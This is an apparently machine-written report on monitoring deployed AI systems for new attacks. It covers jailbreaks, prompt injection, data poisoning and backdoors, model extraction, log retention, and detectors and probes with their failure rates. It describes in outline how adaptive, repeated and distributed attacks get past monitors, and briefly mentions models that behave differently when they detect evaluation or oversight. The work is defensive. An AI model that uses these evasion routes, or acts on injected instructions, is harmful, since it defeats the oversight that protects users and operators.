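# Monitoring deployed AI systems for new adversarial techniques: practice and regulatory requirements

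## Why testing before release is not enough

Organisations monitor AI systems after release to learn how they behave in real use, partly so that they can catch new adversarial techniques, which are repeatable methods of making an AI system act against the intent of its designer or operator. The provider (the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name) normally tries to break its own product before launch. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act also requires a conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements before sale or use. These tests and checks can cover only the techniques that testers know or can invent by then, and people keep finding others. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 four research teams broke AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) in four different ways within ten days.

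### The main families of technique

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), catalogues attacks on machine learning. The main families are jailbreaks, prompt injection, evasion, data poisoning and model extraction. These attacks all exploit the statistical way a model learns its behaviour from data.

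A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block. According to *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), people wrote the earliest jailbreaks by hand and framed the request as role-play. In a harmless example, a pupil whose AI homework tutor will not give finished answers might ask it to play an absent-minded teacher reading the answer key aloud.

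In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. One way to hide them is white text on a white background, which a model can read but a person can't see. This is an old trick for fooling search engines, and *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reports that it has now turned up in a US court filing. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because, as NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains, current designs generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data into a single input, with no clear line between them.

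Evasion works against classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. The attacker alters an input so that the classifier mislabels it but a person still recognizes it. Researchers have done this to a road-sign classifier with a few black and white stickers. Real attackers can use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 cases of evasion among them, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. A test suite built only from sophisticated laboratory methods could miss such attacks.

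Data poisoning happens during training, when an attacker inserts or changes some of the examples from which a model learns. For example, if a spam filter learns from its users' mail, a sender can teach it to block legitimate messages by sending enough junk full of ordinary words. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* points out that attacking can take less effort than defending, since an attacker may need only a few hundred malicious documents. Some poisoning also plants a backdoor, a pattern that changes the model's behaviour only when it appears in an input. Testing will miss the backdoor if no test input contains the pattern.

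Model extraction means learning a model's inner workings by querying it. A rival might send a translation service thousands of ordinary sentences and train an imitation on the replies. Attackers can then practice on the imitation. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who trained an imitation of a commercial email-protection system, studied it, and used what they learned to get past the real one.

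This report distinguishes between flaws, attacks, incidents and near misses, and between providers and deployers. A recruitment assistant that ranks CVs and follows any instruction it finds in one has a flaw, which is a condition in an AI system that allows harmful effects or policy violations, whether or not anyone has exploited it. An applicant who hides a line telling the assistant to rank her first carries out an attack. If a better candidate loses an interview because of it, that is an incident, and if the recruiter notices the odd ranking before sending the invitations, it is a near miss. The company that built and sells the assistant is its provider. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Only the provider can retrain the model, but it may never see the CVs that the employer receives.

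### How a system becomes insecure without changing

A model that passed its tests can become less secure after release even if its parameters don't change. The most direct cause is that attackers learn. Many tests replay a fixed list of known attacks, whereas a real attacker reads the system's response and revises the next attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks tuned to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the tuned attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. Vassilev and colleagues describe two earlier cases, in which one team circumvented 13 defences against evasion and another bypassed 10 methods of detecting altered inputs.

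An experiment by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) shows the same effect on a single model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. The model resisted known prompt injections fairly well, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they were not designed for, including a bank and a travel service. The model is two years old and long superseded, so the percentages are out of date, but the gap between them is still instructive because only the attackers' knowledge had changed.

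Attackers can also succeed by repeating an attack. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work later. NIST reports that when CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each try had an independent 57% chance of success, the team would almost always have succeeded within 25 tries, so some of the tasks probably failed however often the team tried them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that success rates for prompt injection were falling over time, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

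Simply testing with more attacks may not help. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that the many attacks found by a red team (people who attack a system on its owner's behalf) may consist of one attack repeated. More fundamentally, Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those that exist for some ciphers under stated conditions. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new discovery can defeat them.

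A system's surroundings change as well. A deployer may connect an unchanged model to a company database, a web browser or a payment tool, and each connection gives attackers another place to put instructions and the model another way to do damage. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. Every model was hijacked at least once, with success rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same model could be much more vulnerable in one role than in another. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.9% of the time when it called software tools and 16.2%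 when it operated a screen with mouse and keyboard. Different tasks in the two roles may explain part of the gap, but a provider that had tested only the first role would still have had a poor estimate of the model's vulnerability in the second.

Techniques can also transfer from one model to another. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two additional ones. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. But none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A single participant contributed a family of nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attack that somebody discovers on one provider's product can therefore work on a competitor's, which is a strong practical reason for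 providers to share warnings.

These rates do not show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers seldom have. The organisers had also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But an agent may process thousands of outside documents a day, so even a low rate matters. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for use against agents.

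### What NIST found about monitoring

If testing before release is not enough, organisations have to keep monitoring their systems after deployment. The broadest survey of how well they do this is NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which CAISI published in March 2026. It gives two further reasons not to rely on testing before release. Controlled environments leave out the variety of real use, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently at other times.

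CAISI first drafted a set of categories from 23 papers. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops: one for 33 federal officials, one for 26 invited specialists from universities, companies and civil society, and one for 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. Rao and colleagues put the number of outside experts at about 200. The reading list grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from the papers into six kinds of monitoring.

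| Kind of monitoring | Question | A difficulty that participants or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Noticing when performance declines or data drift |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Too little research on how users and systems influence each other |
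| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does the system follow regulations and directives? | Complicated and changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Defining measures of benefit |

Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring as "nascent". Participants wanted standards to monitor against but could not find them. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and others did not know what to do after finding an anomaly. Several public databases collect AI incidents, but each applies its own criteria, and the term "AI incident" has no settled definition. Companies also have weak incentives to monitor, because monitoring costs money, customers may not pay for it, and disclosing a problem may expose a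 company to legal claims. Some organisations lack staff who could recognise an attack on an AI system.

All this evidence is testimony, which CAISI took down in notes without recordings. CAISI did not measure whether any monitoring method catches anything. The survey is a valuable account of what practitioners find difficult, and it is hard to dismiss because officials and companies raise the same complaints that appear in published papers. It is much less useful for finding out which methods work.

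The survey contains surprisingly little on security. NIST's definition of security monitoring covers "adversarial attacks and misuse", but the discussion fills only about half a page. The only barrier it lists as specific to the category is deceptive behaviour by the AI system itself, such as cooperating only while someone is watching. Both sample quotations for the category are also about scheming models rather than people attacking a system from outside. A lack of literature does not explain the short discussion, since security took up a larger share of the papers than of the workshop discussion. Rao and colleagues discuss the reporting of incidents, flaws and vulnerabilities at more length among the problems common to all six categories. There, one participant could not tell where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to a conventional software vulnerability. But the survey does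 not follow a new adversarial technique from its first appearance to a repaired defence.

To deal with new attacks after release, an organisation has to record what its system receives and does, because it cannot investigate an attack it has no record of. It then has to search those records for suspicious activity, including attacks that nobody has yet labelled. This is usually done with detectors, which are programs that score inputs, outputs or internal activity for signs of attack. The organisation also needs a way for researchers and users to report what its own staff missed. When a possible technique is found, somebody must confirm that it works and judge how serious it is before engineers repair the defences, often while the system is still running. Because techniques transfer between models, the organisation then has to decide what to share with others, and how soon. Sometimes the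 law also requires it to report to the authorities.

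## What organisations record, and who can see it

Someone investigating a suspicious result needs to know what went into the system, what it did, who was using it and which version was running. One organisation rarely holds all of this information, because several companies usually run an AI product together and each sees a different part of it. Their contracts may also forbid some of them to keep what they see.

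### The records that monitoring needs

The most basic records are prompts and outputs. Without them, an investigator who hears of a harmful answer cannot tell a jailbreak from a model's mistake on an ordinary question. A single exchange may not be enough to identify an attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. Each variation may look like a clumsy question, so the investigator needs to see the series to recognise the attack.

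A log of prompts and final answers will miss many prompt injections. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to email the user's contacts to a stranger. The agent sends the email and gives the user a good summary. The only evidence of the attack is in the page's text and the tool call, the command the agent used to send the email. A log without tool calls and retrieved documents would have missed nearly all the successful attacks in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. The log also needs to include the text as the agent read it, because the page may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

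Detector scores are worth keeping even when they are too low to set off an alarm. Someone who is adjusting a jailbreak to get past a detector may produce a series of scores that gradually fall towards the threshold. Without the scores, the attempts look like unrelated requests. OpenAI may store its classifiers' outputs in its abuse-monitoring logs, along with prompts and responses.

Account and payment records reveal attacks spread over many accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which many accounts asked Anthropic's model Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Account records also help with stolen credentials, since a thief's requests may look ordinary except that they come from someone other than the account holder. OpenAI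 keeps a separate audit log of administrative events, such as changes to access keys, even for customers whose prompts it does not store.

A log should show which model and safeguards handled each request, including their versions. If an update to a detector lets an old jailbreak through for three days, the successful attacks will look unrelated until someone sorts them by version. Engineers also need version records to recreate the conditions under which an attack worked.

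### One request, three companies

The recruitment assistant from the previous section is an example of how these records get divided. The employer subscribes to the assistant, and the software company that sells it is the application provider. The provider has not trained its own model, so its software sends requests to a model developer through an API, an interface for programs.

The applicant submits her CV, which contains a hidden instruction to rank her first. The application extracts the text, including the hidden line, adds its own instructions and the job description, and sends everything to the model. The model returns a ranking and a tool call to book an interview. The application books the interview and shows the employer the ranking.

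| Record | Employer | Application provider | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CV | Yes | Usually | Only if the application sends the file |
| Full text sent to the model | Rarely | Yes | Yes, but it may not be allowed to store it |
| Which words came from the applicant | Only by opening the CV and finding the hidden line | Yes | Often unclear |
| The model's tool call | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
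| What the tool then did | Sees the booking | Yes | Only if the application sends the result back |
| Similar attempts elsewhere | No | Among its own customers | Among all applications that use its model |

The application provider may be the only one of the three that can recognise this attack. The employer sees a ranking that looks normal. The developer receives the hidden line, but an instruction to rank a candidate first is harmless in itself, and a recruiter could well have written it, so it contains nothing that a detector for dangerous content would look for. The application provider can tell that the line came from a CV, which should not contain instructions to the system, but only if its software records the source of each piece of text.

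The developer has a different advantage because it could see the same attack across many products. If the same hidden line turns up in forty recruitment products, each application provider may see only one odd case.

Other companies may hold parts of the record. When a customer uses a model through a cloud company, the logs may stay with that company. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a reply on Microsoft's support forum, Singh (2025) explained that Microsoft's cloud service kept prompts for up to 30 days and that OpenAI had no access to them. An agent may also send data to outside tools, whose operators have their own retention policies. The logs that participants described to Rao and colleagues are therefore scattered partly because of contracts, and better software alone will not bring them together.

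The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, which anyone can download to run a copy on their own machines. The developer does not receive the requests sent to these copies, and it cannot count the copies, watch for attacks on them or force their operators to install a fix. It has to learn of new techniques from published research, users' reports or attacks on any version it hosts itself. An attacker can also practise on a private copy unobserved and then try the attack on someone else's product, because techniques transfer between models. The developer of a closed model likewise cannot monitor a copy that a customer runs on its own premises, unless the contract gives the developer access to the logs.

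### What the laboratories keep

The usual retention period for business customers who use a model through an API is 30 days. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. Customers with sensitive data can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI stores no prompts or responses except images that may show child sexual abuse. Automated checks still examine each request as it arrives, but nobody can review it later.

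Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention of conversations with its most capable models, even for organisations that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, which have included Claude Fable 5.2 since November. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

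Many banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses found this hard to accept, and both companies have since designed compromises. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing in August, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* followed in September. In both designs, the customer can keep the conversations in storage it controls, while the developer's automated systems search them for patterns across sessions. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but does not see the conversation. Anthropic's system sends its flags to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic is introducing its system in phases, and some eligible customers can meanwhile use the Fable models with zero retention. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Anthropic still requires customers to store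 data its systems can monitor. OpenAI can still withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate a severe risk, and its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

These compromises should work better for familiar attacks than for new ones. An automated system can report a pattern it has learned to recognise, but a person usually has to read the conversation to work out an unfamiliar technique. Under the new arrangements that person works for the customer, and may have only one example and nothing to compare it with. The developer has the other examples but can't read this one unless the customer shares it.

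Retention in chat products can be much longer. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation in its chat products for organisations as a violation, the company keeps the conversation for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Consumers who let Anthropic train on their chats agree to have them kept for five years, according to a summary by Plushcap (2025), and the company also uses these data to improve its misuse classifiers.

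### Studying conversations without reading them

Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights, is a system for finding patterns in large numbers of conversations without having people read them. As Tamkin and colleagues describe it, the research version works as follows:

1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
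2. The system converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups similar answers into clusters.
3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
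5. Another model checks the summaries and removes clusters that still reveal something private.
6. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, and an analyst explores them on a map.

In a test on 19,476 artificial chats, Clio put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so a provider can afford to repeat it often.

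For safety work, Anthropic leaves out steps 3 and 5 and allows a few authorised staff to trace the results back to accounts. With this version, it found many accounts using the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for gaps in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a model rate how concerning each conversation was and compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags, cluster by cluster. The two generally agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers often missed translations of explicit text and wrongly flagged statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. Finding gaps this way takes little effort, but because the ratings also came from a model, the comparison would not reveal an attack that both the model and the classifiers missed.

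Clio finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, which is its main weakness for catching new techniques. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is no use for spotting a single case of extreme misuse, and a new jailbreak may begin as a single case. It also cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Even the safety version excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

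Its summaries can also mislead. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a question asking the model to find a problem in every conversation will lead it to report problems, and that summaries sometimes overstate safety issues. Anthropic dropped one question from a study because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards, which affected less than 5% of the categories in each study. This is a sensible precaution, but as a result the published data contain a good deal about what people misuse Claude for and very little about their techniques.

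Anthropic and outside researchers disagree about how well Clio protects privacy. Before Anthropic released the data, specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a stronger attacker, who plants conversations among those Clio analyses. They ran their own copy of Clio on artificial medical chats mixed with real public ones. Knowing only a patient's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, since the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled from a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that privacy then depends on the attack being impractical, and that outsiders who know a study's design have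 a better chance. The experiment shows that the models doing the monitoring are open to prompt injection from the conversations they read, but not that anyone has exposed a real user.

### Longer or shorter retention

The case for keeping conversations longer is that some attacks develop slowly and some techniques are recognised only afterwards. Anthropic argues that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and immediately discarding it is not enough. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* adds that the company also wants to use stored data to catch new jailbreaks and reduce false alarms. When a technique becomes known, old logs can show who used it first and whom it harmed. If attackers have been using it for six weeks, a 30-day log has lost the first twelve days. Keeping flagged conversations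 for two years is of limited help, because a technique that the detectors missed will be among the unflagged conversations. Keeping old detector scores doesn't solve this either, since a better detector needs the original text.

However, the logs contain medical questions, legal advice, trade secrets and working attacks, and the longer they are stored, the more a thief or dishonest employee could take. A company also cannot fully guarantee deletion. In its response to the New York Times' demands for user data, OpenAI listed deletion after 30 days for several products, but always with an exception for legal obligations. Strict retention rules could also reduce what developers see, if the rules drive cautious customers to run open-weight models on their own machines.

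Keeping conversations for a few weeks, with tightly restricted access, seems justified for the most capable models because many attacks are visible only across a series of interactions. The case for keeping everyone's conversations for years is much weaker. Nobody can yet say whether 30 days is the right period, because neither company's announcement gives the number of attacks found only through stored conversations or the age of those conversations.

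## Detecting attacks that nobody has labelled yet

Stored conversations are only useful if someone can find the attacks among them. Detectors do most of the searching, but most detectors learn from examples already labelled as attacks, and a new technique has no labelled examples.

### How a detector learns, and why it goes out of date

To train a detector, developers collect and label harmful and harmless conversations. The detector gives each one a score, and training adjusts its parameters until the harmful ones generally score higher. The developers then run it on harmless conversations and set a threshold that only a small share of them, say 0.1%, exceed. That share is the false-positive rate. A higher threshold means fewer false positives but more missed attacks.

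Developers can train a classifier on artificial examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic generated training data from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution. The company can extend the list and generate more examples to cover a new threat, but only after somebody has discovered that threat.

A detector learns whatever differences separate the two sets of examples, including superficial ones. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, noticed that many popular jailbreaks of 2023 contained the phrase "if you have understood" near the end. A detector might learn to rely on that phrase and then miss later jailbreaks that omit it. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the inputs a system receives no longer resemble those it was trained or tested on.

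Harmless traffic can also differ from the training data, which produces false alarms. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds using a curated set of instructions, and these thresholds should have flagged 5% of harmless prompts. On prompts from real users, one of their detectors flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. A provider that set its thresholds this way would have several times as many false alarms as it had planned, even if nobody attacked it.

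### Letting a detector label its own training data

Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a detector goes out of date. Their dataset runs from late February to late December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from real users. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks simulate what people might have used each day. To make these, the researchers took 76 jailbreaks from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. They drew ten a day, favouring those that were popular or rising fast, and combined each with a harmful request. Most of the remaining jailbreaks in the dataset came from online forums, and the researchers checked them by hand.

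One detector was trained on the first month of data and never retrained. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Having people label each week's traffic to retrain the detector is expensive, so Piet and colleagues had the detector label the prompts instead. They added the week's prompts to the training data as if those labels were correct, then retrained the detector.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught at 1% false positives | Jailbreaks caught at 0.1% false positives |
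|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, self-labelling cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, matching human labelling. It worked because jailbreaks changed gradually. A new variant was similar enough to the old ones for the detector to label it correctly, and retraining on those labels then helped the detector recognise variants that differed slightly more.

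The method needs enough hand-labelled data at the start, because the detector's early mistakes become training data and it can learn to repeat them. With one week of hand-labelled data instead of a month, the self-labelling detector could no longer reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% with human labels. Retraining it monthly instead of weekly lowered the figure to 95.6%, almost the same as not retraining at all.

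The dataset also favours the method. Most of its jailbreaks combine the same 76 texts with different requests, every attack is a single message, and the study assumes that attackers do not try to evade the detector. A real attacker who knew that the detector learned from live traffic might try to poison its training data.

Self-labelling works badly against a technique that looks nothing like the old ones. Piet and colleagues tried two families of computer-generated jailbreaks that were absent from the dataset, and the self-labelling detector caught only 10% and 14% of those that succeeded. For such cases they built a separate monitor, which tests what a suspicious prompt does and ignores how it is worded:

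1. A content filter checks the model's answer. If the answer is harmless, the monitor stops there.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it, which may be a jailbreak.
3. The monitor inserts ten other harmful requests into that text, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a test model.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

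A general-purpose jailbreak works with many different requests, whereas other prompts usually do not. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the successful jailbreaks in the dataset, fewer than the self-labelling detector caught. But it also caught 51% of the successful attacks from one new family and 79% from the other. Its performance stayed constant over the ten months because it does not learn from past jailbreaks.

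However, the monitor acts only after a model has given a harmful answer, so it cannot prevent a new jailbreak's first success. It misses jailbreaks that work for only one request. It would probably also miss most prompt injections, because a hijacked agent may produce no harmful text for the filter to find. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new techniques for analysts, because its false-positive rate may be too high for automatic retraining.

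### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A detector can also flag any input that differs from its training data, without first deciding whether it is harmful. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed why this might help. They tested Llama Guard, a widely used guardrail (a detector that blocks unsafe prompts), on 100 harmful requests. It blocked 72% of the requests when they were written in plain language, 50% when the same requests were put in a role-play template, 20% inside program code, and 12% in an encoding that looks like random letters.

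Their own guardrail, AdaptiveGuard, uses a small language model to turn each prompt x into a list of numbers, f(x). It then measures how far this list is from the average for safe training prompts and from the average for unsafe ones, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

Here μ is one of the two averages and Σ describes how the training prompts vary. A difference from μ counts for more in directions where the training prompts vary little. AdaptiveGuard flags a prompt as unfamiliar if its distance to the nearer average exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts.

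In a test on 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, AdaptiveGuard recognised about 96% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar. About 97% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks, but that figure is high partly because more than half of the test prompts were jailbreaks. The figures imply that it flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, 10 million harmless conversations would produce 350,000 false alarms. The attacks may also have been less new to AdaptiveGuard than the test suggests, since its training included 17,176 jailbreaks from another collection as examples of unfamiliar input.

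An unfamiliar input may be harmless. One of the ten attack types consists of requests translated into Zulu, and a detector that flags them may also flag a Zulu speaker's question about the weather.

A provider can also monitor the mix of suspected attacks for changes. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm for such changes, while an ordinary guardrail continues to check each prompt. A standard significance test repeated every hour will eventually produce a false positive, so the alarm needs a test designed for continuous checking.

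At least one guardrail in production is already backed by a system that searches live traffic for new forms of jailbreak and for harmful subjects the guardrail does not yet cover. The system, described in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), updates the guardrail after confirming a find. The paper's experiments cover three jailbreak techniques and three harmful subjects found this way.

### Reading the model's internal activity

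A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations. Rewording a harmful request changes the text, but the model still has to identify what the user wants before it can help, so a probe may be able to detect the request from the activations. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) found consistent differences between the activations for jailbreaks and for ordinary prompts in several open models. Probes also add very little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

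*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that the company Reflection AI built for its model Beam, which reads the model's activations. The company divided long agent sessions into chunks, such as a single request or action, and trained the probe on about a million chunks that a language model had labelled. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text instead, caught 72.7%. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged 0.56%. It slowed Beam's output by 0.6% when it ran on an extra processor. However, language models reading the text did better than the probe on short, isolated requests at low false-positive rates.

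Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had recorded against Beam. The probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours, at least one successful attack went unflagged. Gray Swan's attacking agent had received no feedback from the probe and could not adapt to it, so future attacks might be harder to catch.

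Probes suffer from distribution shift as well. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. One existing design missed 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% in long ones. A new design, which looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text, missed only 3% of attacks in long prompts, but it missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. The findings helped Google to deploy probes in Gemini.

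Tehabsim and colleagues obtained much worse results with four types of internal detector on four older open models. They tested the detectors on twelve families of published jailbreaks and set the thresholds using real users' prompts. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, no detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average. Yet some of the same detectors had an AUROC of up to 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. An attack can score higher than most harmless prompts and still fall below the threshold, because the few highest-scoring harmless prompts determine the threshold. Training data may partly explain the contrast with Alfano and colleagues, since the simple probe in this study was trained on only 1,600 prompts.

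Adding examples of a missed attack can also make a detector worse at catching others. On one model, a detector caught 0.2% of one jailbreak family. After Tehabsim and colleagues added similar attacks to its reference data, it caught 100% of that family, but its average detection rate for the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%.

Attackers can practise on a private copy of a detector. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, found that attacks prepared this way evaded each of the existing monitors they tested at least 79% of the time, at a false-positive rate of 1%. To counter this, they fine-tune the model so that its activations point in a secret direction whenever it produces forbidden content, and their monitor checks for that direction. Attackers can still build the same kind of monitor, but they have to guess the direction,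 so practising helps them less. This more than halved the evasion rate. However, their monitor still missed between 34% and 68% of harmful answers from attacks that did not try to evade it.

### Linking events across sessions and accounts

Attacks spread over many sessions or accounts need a different kind of detector. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which one model divides a hacking task into pieces that look like ordinary engineering and hands them to agents in separate accounts. A standard monitor caught it only a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks. Real attackers used a similar method in a campaign against thirty targets, which Anthropic uncovered in 2025 by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

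Brown and colleagues' monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reviews them together. The researchers tested the monitor by hiding attacks in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it detected 81% to 87% of attack campaigns and refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor detected 75% at a similar refusal rate. With a hundred to one, the new monitor detected 66% and the standard one 55%, and both refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations. Attacks are usually much rarer in real traffic, so these detection rates are probably optimistic.

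Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor. To the researchers' surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of the same jailbreak across accounts. This helps find new techniques, since a burst of similar, slightly odd requests can attract attention before anyone understands what they do.

*Magnet* (2026) adds up what each user has obtained over time. A login form and a program for sending emails are each harmless on their own, but someone who requests both in separate sessions may be preparing to steal passwords, or may just be building a website.

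Accounts run by the same attacker are easiest to link when the attacker is careless. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) discusses a campaign that sent more than 151 million exchanges through over 3,500 accounts in three months. Anthropic linked the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt. A relay, which forwards its customers' requests through many accounts, is much harder to recognise. One relay forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. If forwarded requests follow the same statistical pattern as those of ordinary users, no monitor can distinguish them from the requests alone. A provider could slow down a group of suspected accounts and see whether the work moves to others. But a legitimate team that switches accounts when one slows down would also trigger this test 82% to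 98% of the time.

### When nearly every alarm is false

Attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The detector finds 95 attacks but also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, staff need about 840 hours to review them all.

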